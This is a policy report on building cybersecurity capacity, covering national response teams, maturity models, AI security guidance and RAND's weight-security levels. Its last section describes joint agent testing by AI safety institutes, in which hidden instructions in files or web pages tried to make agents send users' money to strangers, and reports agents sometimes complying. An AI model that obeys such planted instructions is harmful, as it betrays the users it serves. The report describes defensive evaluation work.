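A national team needs a mandate from the government or from legislation before it needs software. Someone has to decide whom the team serves and what it may and must do for them. The government also has to decide where to place the team. Vanuatu and Belgium put theirs in the prime minister's office, Tanzania and Finland in the communications regulator, and Brazil and Austria in the organisation that registers internet domain names. Duijnhoven and colleagues recommend no single arrangement, but they point out that a team serving only critical infrastructure costs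 much less than one serving every company and citizen.

A national team usually has limited authority to enter the systems of the organisations it serves. It mostly coordinates the response, analyses threats and gives advice, so a ministry that ignores it remains exposed.

The team then chooses its services, hires people and sets up a way to track incidents. It needs telephones and email that keep working during an attack, and at least three members to cover illness, holidays and resignations. Visits to established teams help new ones learn how others work.

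Exercises show whether the arrangements work. In a typical drill, organisers describe a fictional attack, and participants investigate it, contact their counterparts and decide whom to warn. They may discover, for example, that nobody answers the emergency number. Singapore hosts an annual drill for the national teams of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and partner countries. The first in-person edition, described in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CERTs from ASEAN Member States Gather in Singapore for the First Time*, used a scenario about remote-access devices at the edge of a network. Participants also tried out the information-sharing system of the regional response team that ASEAN launched in 2024.

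A team that wants to work with others worldwide can apply to join FIRST. The process has 15 steps and takes about seven months:

- The candidate finds two member teams to sponsor it. The main sponsor should come from outside the candidate's parent organisation.
- It assesses itself with SIM3, a maturity model for response teams.
- The main sponsor checks the results and visits, in person or by video, then writes a report. Both sponsors write letters of support.
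- FIRST's secretariat and membership committee review the application, existing members can object, and the board votes.

A rejected team can reapply once its situation has changed enough. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, helps national teams with the process as part of its assessment and team-building programmes, according to a flyer from FIRST.

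FIRST sets minimum scores for only 11 SIM3 parameters. These include the team's mandate, authority, code of conduct and handling of confidential information, but none concerns its tools. Membership is therefore good evidence that others can reach a team and trust it with confidential information, but weak evidence that the team can analyse new malware. FIRST also admits companies' product security teams, so private developers can belong to the same network as governments. AI companies and regulators could use a similar arrangement to exchange incident reports.

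### How SIM3 scores a team

Incident response teams have used SIM3, the Security Incident Management Maturity Model, since 2009. Its original version has 44 parameters: 10 on organisation, 7 on staff, 10 on tools and 17 on processes. A team gets a level from 0 to 4 on each parameter. At level 0, nobody has thought about it. At level 1, staff know what to do but have not written it down. At level 2, they have written it down, and at level 3, the head of the team has approved it. At level 4, an authority above the team also checks it regularly and gives feedback.

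The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, turned these levels into three stages for national teams, and Duijnhoven and colleagues adopted the stages for use worldwide. The table shows the minimum levels for some of the parameters.

| Parameter | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Enough staff to cover absences | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Internal training | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Incident tracking system | 1 | 2 | 3 |
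| Tools for detecting incidents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Process for resolving incidents | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Secure handling of information | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Audit and feedback | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A new team can reach the basic stage with informal practice in 27 of the 44 parameters. It needs formal approval in nine others, nearly all of them about its organisation. Duijnhoven and colleagues suggest aiming for the advanced stage one or two years later. This path is realistic for a poor country because most of the early work needs political agreement more than expensive equipment.

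The scores depend on documentation even more than the laboratory stars do. A parameter automatically gets level 4 if national cybersecurity law clearly covers it, although Duijnhoven and colleagues warn that the team still has to put the law into practice. An advanced team needs only an unapproved written process for resolving incidents, and its knowledge of detection tools can be unwritten. These requirements are probably low because national teams mainly coordinate, which is the reason the framework gives for its low requirements on prevention. According to the framework's text, advanced teams need at least level 3 for all staff, tool and process parameters, but its table sets a lower minimum for ten of them.

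SIM3 contains few standards that an outsider could test directly. One is that a person should respond to a report from another team within two working days. An auditor could send an unannounced report and time the reply, which would be harder to prepare for than a request to see the policy.

Peer review makes the scores more reliable. An experienced member of another team goes through the self-assessment with the staff, preferably on site. All members of the EU's network of response teams combine self-assessment with peer review. A wider European community, TF-CSIRT, lets teams progress from listed to accredited (here only a grade of membership) to certified, and requires a SIM3 assessment for the last step. By March 2019, 25 teams had earned certification, seven of them national.

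ENISA made its version of the model more demanding in 2022, in a revision by Dufkova, Stikvoort and colleagues, and an interim second version of SIM3 replaced the first in 2023. The *SIM3 v2 interim standard* lists Brazil, Japan, Slovakia and Vietnam among the countries adopting SIM3. However, the people who promote SIM3 also helped to develop it. Stikvoort, of the Open CSIRT Foundation, co-wrote both the worldwide framework and the EU revision, and the foundation maintains SIM3 and certifies its auditors. An independent comparison of teams' scores with how quickly they contain attacks would be more persuasive than evidence of further adoption.

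### Oxford's model for whole countries

A good response team cannot make up for weak courts or a shortage of engineers. The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre at the University of Oxford therefore developed the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations, which assesses countries on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Examples of what reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| Policy and strategy | National strategy, incident response, protection of critical infrastructure |
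| Culture and society | Users' awareness of risks, trust in online services, ways to report cybercrime |
| Knowledge and capabilities | School and university courses, professional training, research |
| Legal and regulatory frameworks | Cybercrime laws, and the ability of police and courts to apply them |
| Standards and technologies | Software quality, technical controls, vulnerability disclosure |

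Reviewers read documents and hold group discussions in the country with officials, companies, academics, police and civil society. They then place each area at one of five stages. At the start-up stage, people may have discussed a problem but have done little about it. At the formative stage, work has begun but is new or disorganised. At the established stage, the system works and there is evidence that it does. At the strategic stage, the country has chosen its priorities according to its needs, and at the dynamic stage it can change them quickly as threats change. The review ends with recommendations for reaching higher stages.

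More than 200 experts contributed to the model, and reviewers have used it in more than 50 countries, according to GFCE's *Assess national cybersecurity capacity using a maturity model*. Britain and Norway have supported the reviews, and the World Bank and ITU are among the partners that help carry them out.

The dynamic stage suits a field without a control list because a country can reach it only if it keeps adapting. The weakness is that much of the reviewers' evidence comes from people describing their own institutions, so the result can depend on who attends. If the police don't attend, reviewers may hear about a cybercrime law only from the officials who wrote it. A practical test, such as asking investigators to obtain evidence from a foreign company, would reveal more.

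### The ASEAN-Singapore centre

Southeast Asian countries have practical reasons to train together. Nine ASEAN members now have linked instant-payment systems, so an attack on a payment company in one country can affect shoppers in another. Singapore began a S$10 million regional programme in 2016 and opened the ASEAN-Singapore Cybersecurity Centre of Excellence in 2019. CNA's *Singapore to pump in S$30m for new regional cybersecurity training centre* describes plans for the centre to provide policy research and training, technical training for response teams, and virtual exercises in defending networks.

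The centre had trained more than 2,200 people by October 2026, working with over 40 partners, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *我国未来五年再拨3000万元 加强亚细安网络安全韧性*. Participants came from ASEAN, the Pacific islands and elsewhere. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Press Releases* confirm that Singapore committed a further S$30 million over five years that month. The money will go to incident response, protection of critical infrastructure, AI-related cybersecurity risks and cyber diplomacy.

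Singapore's new commitment averages S$6 million a year, up from about S$3.75 million. The country had planned to spend its first S$30 million over five years but stretched it over eight. The government will release the new money in phases, as projects and priorities require. The first S$30 million works out to roughly S$13,600 for each of the 2,200 participants, although it also paid for other regional work.

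The number of participants has grown more slowly recently. The centre had trained about 1,600 officials by October 2023, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Deepens Commitment to a Secure Cyberspace Through Capacity Building* (2023), so it added only about 600 in the next three years. The slowdown may be an improvement if the courses became longer or more practical. In 2023 Singapore introduced a multi-level leadership programme. Its foundation course concentrates on diplomacy, international law and norms, with some technical content. Senior officials can then take an advanced course with real cases and projects of their own, and former participants can return for closed-door meetings with experts.

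These courses prepare officials for negotiations and help them find counterparts abroad, but finishing the foundation course does not necessarily prepare someone to contain an attack. The same applies to the fellowship Singapore runs with the UN, which had trained more than 140 people from 97 countries by 2025, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

CNA reported in 2018 that an international committee would develop measures of training needs and of the programme's effectiveness, but the announcements of 2023 and 2026 list only partners, programmes and participants. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, set a better standard in October 2026 when she said that courses should complement each other and that participants should improve their country's practical ability when they go home. The centre could check for this improvement by comparing how national teams perform in regional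 drills before and after their staff attend courses.

### Duplicated courses, departing staff and donor cuts

Teo's remark about duplication reflects an old problem. Several donors may each offer an introductory course to the same small ministry, because such courses are easy to organise and quickly add to the number of people trained. The ministry sends whoever is free. Hohmann, Pirang and Benner, in *Advancing Cybersecurity Capacity Building* (2017), criticised poor coordination in the field and argued that recipient countries should have more control over the programmes.

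In 2021, UN member states agreed that capacity-building on cybersecurity should respond to needs that countries identify themselves. This is difficult when donors control the funding. For example, a foreign ministry that wants support in UN negotiations may offer a course on cyber diplomacy to a government whose most urgent need is reliable backups.

Successful training can also make a shortage worse. Banks and technology companies pay far more than most governments, so an official who earns a respected certificate may soon leave. The country keeps the skill if the person moves to a local bank, but the national team has to train someone new. Governments can reduce this risk through better pay, written procedures and several trained people for each task, but not by giving another scholarship to the team's only expert.

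The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), which began in The Hague in 2015, brings together governments, companies and other organisations to improve coordination. It matches requests for help with possible donors and runs Cybil, an online library of projects and guidance. The forum can show a donor that a similar course already exists, but it cannot make the donor fund something else.

Cybersecurity capacity-building now has less American support. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the forum. The government had already closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025 after cancelling most of its programmes. USAID's work had included cybersecurity projects in Ukraine. Britain has also announced it will cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027.

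The total effect on cybersecurity is hard to calculate, because governments pay for this work from aid, defence and foreign-policy budgets. But relying on one funder is clearly dangerous. In April 2025 the American contract that pays for running the CVE catalogue came within a day of expiring before the government extended it. Defenders everywhere, including in countries that contribute nothing to the cost, use the catalogue to identify flaws. Singapore's new money helps Southeast Asia but is far too little to replace what the larger donors have withdrawn.

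### Capacity scores and actual harm

Researchers who study whether capacity reduces harm face two difficulties. Rich countries can afford both better institutions and newer computers, so wealth may explain their high capacity scores and fewer infections. Capable countries also detect and report more attacks, which can make them look less safe.

*Cybersecurity capacity-building: cross-national benefits and international divides* (Creese, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) addresses the first problem statistically. It compares maturity scores from Oxford's reviews of 73 countries with outcomes for internet users, allowing for differences such as national wealth and internet use. Countries with higher maturity scores still tended to have better outcomes. This supports investment in capacity, but the countries were not chosen at random and, as in aviation, good government may explain both the scores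 and the outcomes. Several of the researchers were also connected to the Oxford centre that created the scores.

In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten examined one kind of help more directly. They tested whether countries with national centres for helping users remove infections had done better at cleaning up Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of computers and that defenders had cut off from its controllers. The infected machines kept sending connection requests, so the researchers could estimate how quickly each country cleaned them up without relying on that country's own reports.

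The centres had no visible effect. A country's general level of digital development and its use of unlicensed software explained much of the difference between countries. Conficker is only one worm, and internet providers may have ignored it because it was no longer an active threat. Even so, a direct measure of infected computers is stronger evidence about results than a maturity score. The finding suggests that a new institution can exist for years without affecting the security of people's computers.

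Vanuatu had a national response team, based in the prime minister's office, but an attack in November 2022 still took government systems offline for weeks. Officials went back to pen and paper, and Australia sent specialists to help rebuild the network. Having a team may have made it easier to call for help, but it did not make up for the weaknesses in the systems the team was meant to protect.

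## Guidance documents for AI developers

Most guidance for AI developers extends ordinary software security to models, training data and prompts. Newer documents also cover dangerous capabilities and AI agents. A small company can follow much of the security advice, but the most demanding measures require the staff and budget of a frontier developer.

### The 2023 guidelines

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the first joint text, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, in November 2023. Agencies from 16 other countries, including Chile, Japan, Nigeria and Singapore, were co-publishers. Security Magazine's *DHS CISA release joint guidelines for secure AI system development* describes the guidelines as the first of their kind with global agreement, although neither China nor India took part.

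The guidelines are voluntary and cover any system that uses machine learning, including one built on another company's model. The table shows how one instruction from each of their four stages would apply to an imaginary bank chatbot that answers customers' questions and can block a lost card.

| Stage | Instruction | What the chatbot's developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Restrict the actions that the AI can trigger | Let the chatbot block a card but not unblock one or move money, and enforce this limit with ordinary software |
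| Secure development | Track AI assets and be able to restore a known good state | Keep dated copies of the model, data and prompts, so that staff can go back to last week's version if someone tampers with today's |
| Secure deployment | Share cryptographic hashes or signatures of model files as soon as training ends | Send the bank a hash, a short code calculated from the file, so that it can recalculate the code and detect any change |
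| Secure operation and maintenance | Treat major updates like new versions | Repeat the security tests after changing the model or its instructions, even if the rest of the software stays the same |

A team can act on these instructions immediately, but the details matter. For example, a hash is useless if an attacker who replaces the model file can also replace the hash.

Other instructions leave more to developers' judgement. NCSC and CISA tell developers to release a system only after "appropriate and effective" security evaluation, but they don't set a standard for passing it. They also exclude safety testing from the document, so a developer could follow every instruction without checking whether its model helps people make weapons.

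The NCSC and CISA guidelines are mainly for companies that use a hosted model or reach one over the internet, as many small firms do. However, the 17 outside contributors were all American or British, and they included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The agencies acknowledge that their approach needs "significant resources" throughout a system's life.

### Later guidance on data, agents and severe risks

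In May 2025, agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*. It covers bad data from suppliers, deliberate poisoning of training data, and drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. The agencies recommend recording where data came from, using digital signatures to detect changes, and restricting access. A small team can do most of this with existing tools, but the team cannot inspect the data that someone else used to train a model.

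Guidance on agents followed a year later, when CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* on 1 May, jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026).

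The number of countries behind these documents has fallen from 18 to four or five. A small group of close allies can probably agree on a text faster, but officials in Nigeria or Chile may find it harder to promote guidance that their own agency did not help write.

The European standards body ETSI has turned similar advice into requirements. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles and adds a fifth stage, the secure disposal of models and data. It builds on the 2023 guidelines and a British code of practice, as techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains. Each provision specifies who is responsible, with "shall" marking a requirement and "should" a recommendation. For example, the standard requires developers to test every model they release but only recommends that they use independent testers.

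A small team can use this structure as a checklist. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counts 72 items in an earlier version that a company could track. ETSI also publishes a guide with examples and a method that a certifier could use to check conformity. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw conflicting ones, but adoption does not by itself oblige companies to comply.

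The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, covers more than security. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of models with "systemic risk", which EU law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Signing is voluntary, but it gives these developers a way to show that they comply with binding law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies that sign must give the EU's AI Office a framework describing how they manage risk.

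The code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model, adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning about it.

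The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, also from July 2025, uses a similar sequence. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published it with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. They advise developers to set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. A model below both lines is in the green zone, and the developer can release it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. In the red zone, the developer should stop development or deployment until the risk falls.

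Shanghai AI Laboratory tested leading models against the framework in 2025 and put them all in the green or yellow zones. Those results are too old to be a good guide to current models, but they show that a laboratory can apply the method. A developer that works in both China and Europe could reuse much of its analysis, since the framework and the EU code both require setting thresholds before testing. But the thresholds may differ, and few small teams have the biologists or security specialists to run the tests.

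### RAND's five security levels

Developers also need to decide how strongly to protect their model weights. The most influential scale for this comes from the American research organisation RAND. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The scale is based on the attackers a developer might face, much as nuclear operators plan around a design basis threat. Each level has a goal and a list of measures that would probably achieve it.

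| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, regular updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, qualified staff always available |
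| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with fewer resources | Restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on data leaving the system, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

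To build the lists, RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. Experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each kind of attacker. RAND generally placed a defence in the lowest level at which the attacker scored above 1 for the method it counters. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it, because an attacker will look for the easiest way in. An attacker who finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server can bypass all the security around the main copy.

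The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024 and said its levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

Others have nevertheless started to use RAND's security levels that way. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends RAND levels for models that reach particular danger thresholds. A draft of the EU code cited SL3, but the final version instead tells companies to set their own security goal. That goal must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, roughly the people SL3 is meant to stop. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes voluntary American standards with three levels modelled on RAND's. The standards would also protect a model's integrity, so that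 nobody could secretly alter it to serve their own interests.

RAND has also extended the approach from model weights to research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the methods that make models better. An employee can pass on an idea in a short conversation, so limits on file transfers do little to protect it. The paper's main recommendation is to divide knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the higher security levels, this could mean isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work, which would considerably hinder ordinary research.

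The most detailed attempt at SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. They start with changes that take years, such as secure buildings, new chips and staff vetting. They want frontier developers to be capable of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of activating it within six months of a decision to do so. Model weights would be kept in an enclave on a network with no outside connection, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave. At one megabit per second, for example, a thief would need about 93 days to copy a one-terabyte model. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, proposes an American national programme to reach this level.

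Nevo, who also worked on the original scale, warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If so, $10,000 buys a more capable attack now than it did in 2024, and the measures listed for SL2 may no longer stop the attackers used to define that level. Someone has to keep updating the lists of measures, even though the definitions can stay the same for years.

### A 40-person company that adapts an open model

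Suppose a 40-person company in Nairobi builds the bank chatbot described above. It downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. It then fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on a small, specialised dataset, using 50 million tokens (short pieces of text) from banks' customer chats. The company rents cloud computers and has 12 engineers, one of whom also handles security.

The EU code's safety chapter would not apply, even if the company sold the chatbot in Europe. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The usual estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the fine-tuning takes about one 300,000th as much computation,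 and the company would have to train on five trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

ETSI's standard does apply, because its definition of a developer includes anyone who adapts a model, whether or not the model is open. If the company also hosts the chatbot and controls the chat data, it is a system operator and a data custodian too, so one engineer may have the duties of all three roles. ETSI acknowledges that some of its provisions for developers suit open models less well.

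RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of a model that is already public. The fine-tuned version is worth securing because it may have memorised customers' details and a competitor could copy it. The company therefore has good reasons to take most SL1 measures and the cheaper SL2 ones, but not to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service. NCSC, CISA and ETSI don't give costs, so the times in the table are rough estimates.

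| Measure | Does it apply? | Can the company afford it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the downloaded model and open it in an isolated environment | Yes, because a model file can carry malicious code | Yes, in about a day |
| Multifactor authentication, minimal access rights and tested backups | Yes | Yes, mostly with tools from its cloud provider |
| Record the source of the training data and remove personal details | Yes | Yes, although it may take several weeks |
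| Repeat security and safety tests after fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, with free public tests and a few days for each release |
| Independent security testing | Yes, because the chatbot handles bank customers' data | Before major releases |
| Response to incidents at any hour | Yes | Only with an on-call rota or an outside service |
| Specialist tests for biological weapons or loss of control | Not for this use | No |
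| Insider-threat programme, elite attack team and isolated network | No | No |

A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model, such as a bank building a chatbot, can easily overlook repeating the safety tests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests, so the original developer's test results may not hold for the bank's chatbot. ETSI requires developers to re-run evaluations on any released model that they intend to use, but the bank should test its fine-tuned version as well as the download.

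Incident response is hard for a small company to staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, even before allowing for holidays and illness. That is over a tenth of the Nairobi company's staff. A large developer can spread the cost across many products. The Nairobi company would benefit more from a shared service or help from the national response team than from another document on incident management.

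The answer would change if the company fine-tuned the same model on virology protocols or code for attacking computers. It might need specialist tests that it could not afford, even though its fine-tuning would still use far less computation than the EU's threshold. The threshold keeps the burden on small firms low, but it is a poor measure of what their training data can add to a model.

### Conflicts, translation and revision

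The texts agree on most practical points, but they use different terms for the same company. NCSC and CISA call the Nairobi firm a "provider", while ETSI calls it a "developer". Under the EU's AI Act, it is not the provider of the model but may be the provider of the chatbot. These differences could easily lead a compliance officer to apply the wrong list of duties.

Some of the advice also conflicts. NCSC and CISA want every product to update automatically by default, while ETSI requires system operators to tell users before they update a model and recommends new security tests after any major update. A bank that has tested one version of a chatbot will not want another to replace it overnight. The chatbot's supplier can satisfy both by installing ordinary security fixes automatically and letting the bank choose when to change the model. The advice on openness is harder to reconcile, since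 NCSC and CISA call for "radical transparency" while RAND's SL4 treats details of the security system as sensitive. A developer could publish its test results and incident reports without publishing the layout of its defences.

ETSI requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks. This is unrealistic for anyone. Even large companies have not solved the problem, and ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls. The Nairobi company could reasonably respond by limiting what the chatbot can do when an attack succeeds.

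Translation can introduce further differences. Chinese uses *anquan* for both safety and security, and Slovene uses *varnost* for both. Slovenia's catalogue entry for the ETSI standard describes AI *varnost* as part of cybersecurity, which is correct for this standard but could lead a reader to think that the standard also covers dangerous capabilities. Translators also have to preserve the difference between "shall" and "should", and deal with errors in the original. ETSI defines "affected entities" as people and technologies that AI systems do *not* directly affect, so a translator has to guess what ETSI meant.

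A country can adopt a standard without translating it. Estonia's national edition of the ETSI standard has been valid since 31 December 2025 and is free to download, but engineers who read no English cannot use it. Japan's government published a Japanese version of the 2023 guidelines. A regional programme could translate guidance into languages that several countries share, with local examples and an agreed glossary.

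The documents change at different speeds. ETSI published a first specification in April 2025 and the European Standard that December. The cyber agencies have mostly added separate texts to the 2023 guidelines, on deployment in 2024, data in 2025 and agents in 2026, and readers have to combine them. The EU plans to review its code at least every two years, which is slow when models change every few months. The IAEA's split between lasting principles and technical manuals would suit small companies better than frequent rewrites of the whole document.

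Frequent revision does not always improve a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments in their frameworks without a clear justification. A public list of changes, with a reason for each, would help outsiders tell whether a company was correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

### Evidence that developers follow the guidance

The most thorough audit covers only large developers. Twenty companies eventually signed the safety commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and twelve had published frameworks by December 2025. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored those twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

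The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by copying their competitors. Some of the weaknesses were in basic management. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

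These scores measure published promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. SaferAI helped develop the scoring criteria, and another group might weight them differently. But the researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each score, so a company that disagrees can point to any passage it thinks they misread.

Signatures are weaker evidence. More than two dozen companies had signed the EU code by August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Several signatories were small firms whose models fell well below the systemic-risk threshold, so their signatures don't show whether small teams can carry out the safety and security chapter.

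A survey that the British government published in 2024 found that nearly half of businesses using or planning to use AI had no specific security practices for it. The survey came before ETSI's standard, relied on self-reporting, and included many companies that only buy AI products. A better test for small developers would be to ask a sample of them to restore last month's model from backup, or to show which tests they repeated after their latest update.

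## Joint testing by AI safety institutes

A developer can follow most of the published guidance and still not know how to run a good test. Since November 2024, government-backed AI safety institutes have been learning to run such tests by testing models together. Their network resembles the OPCW's twinning of chemical laboratories, except that no outside body tests its members' proficiency.

### Ten members

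The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) names ten founders: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the launch brought more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content.

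In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. After the members met in Seoul in July 2026, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), still listed the same ten members.

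Kenya is the only member that is not a high-income economy. It has written test tasks, translated and scored tests in Kiswahili, and helped analyse how AI agents attempted hacking challenges. It has been less visible at meetings. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists representatives of the other nine members at the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, but none from Kenya.

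### Three joint exercises

| Exercise | Led by | Models | What the institutes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages, and cybersecurity |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | Agents, with the fraud and leak tasks in nine languages |

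The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise as a "proof-of-concept". According to Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, the exercise showed that the institutes could test a model in several languages but needed to align their methods.

The second exercise covered five kinds of harm, including violent crime and breaches of privacy (GovInsider, *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*). Korea AISI lists three problems that the exercise exposed: subjective scoring, imperfect translation and the limits of automatic grading. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Baek and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, links to it in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced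 Cyber Risks* (2026).

The third exercise was the largest, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 contributors. In the fraud and leakage strand, some tasks came from a malicious user, such as someone who wanted a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did not carry out the hidden instruction, unless it also refused the harmless request. In a third group, the agent could make an innocent mistake, for example because two contacts had the same name, and it had to avoid the mistake or ask the user what to do.

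Most of the 156 tasks came from seven public benchmarks. The organisers turned questions into instructions for agents and wrote simulated tools, so no real money moved if an agent agreed to transfer stolen funds. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them. Singapore ran the main tests, and the institutes translated the material into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. People fluent in each language then scored what the agents had done. Two further models scored the same material so the institutes could compare automatic grading with human grading.

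The larger agent model passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the smaller one passed 23%. These rates reflect both safety and competence, because an agent could also fail by doing a harmless task badly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the benign tasks. Each model had only one run per language. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

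Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking strand. They tested two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on 40 professional-level challenges from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. In a typical challenge, the model must break into a system or file and find a hidden string of text. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its Intercode attempts and 10.5% of its Cybench attempts, compared with 56.5% and 8.2% for Model F.

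### Where the scores differed

The institutes' results disagree most strikingly on 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions. Kenya's institute recorded the larger model as passing all 13 in Kiswahili. In the Japanese institute's table, neither model passed more than 31% of these tasks in English or Japanese. The Korean institute found that no model successfully refused such attacks in Korean.

The Kiswahili results may differ because the model behaved differently in that language or because the scorers applied different standards. Agents often treated a hidden instruction as ordinary text and did nothing about it. One scorer might pass that response, while another might fail it because the agent had not finished the original job. Different people scored each language, so the figures do not show which explanation is right. If Kenyan and Japanese staff had both scored the same 13 English transcripts,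 the network would know whether the difference came from the scorers or the languages.

Some tasks had no obvious answer. The institutes debated, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some scorers forced every case into pass or fail, while others used "not applicable" more readily. Such choices may explain why the larger model's English pass rate is 57% in the main results but 60% in the French and Korean institutes' sections.

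The automatic judges differed from people far more often. On average, one disagreed with the human scorers on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They were usually too lenient. In one task, they classified a user's request to transfer money out of stolen accounts as benign. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a country whose language has little training data would take the greatest risk by leaving scoring to a machine.

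Canada's institute found that agents that started a harmful task often completed it in English but only partly in Farsi, because they struggled with the translated tools. It expects these models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A regulator who saw only the number of completed harmful tasks could mistake this lack of capability for safety.

The published findings also need checking. The detailed analysis of the hacking strand shows that Model E did worse when testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F was largely unaffected. The summary of key findings in the same report swaps the two models, and UK AISI's web page repeats the error.

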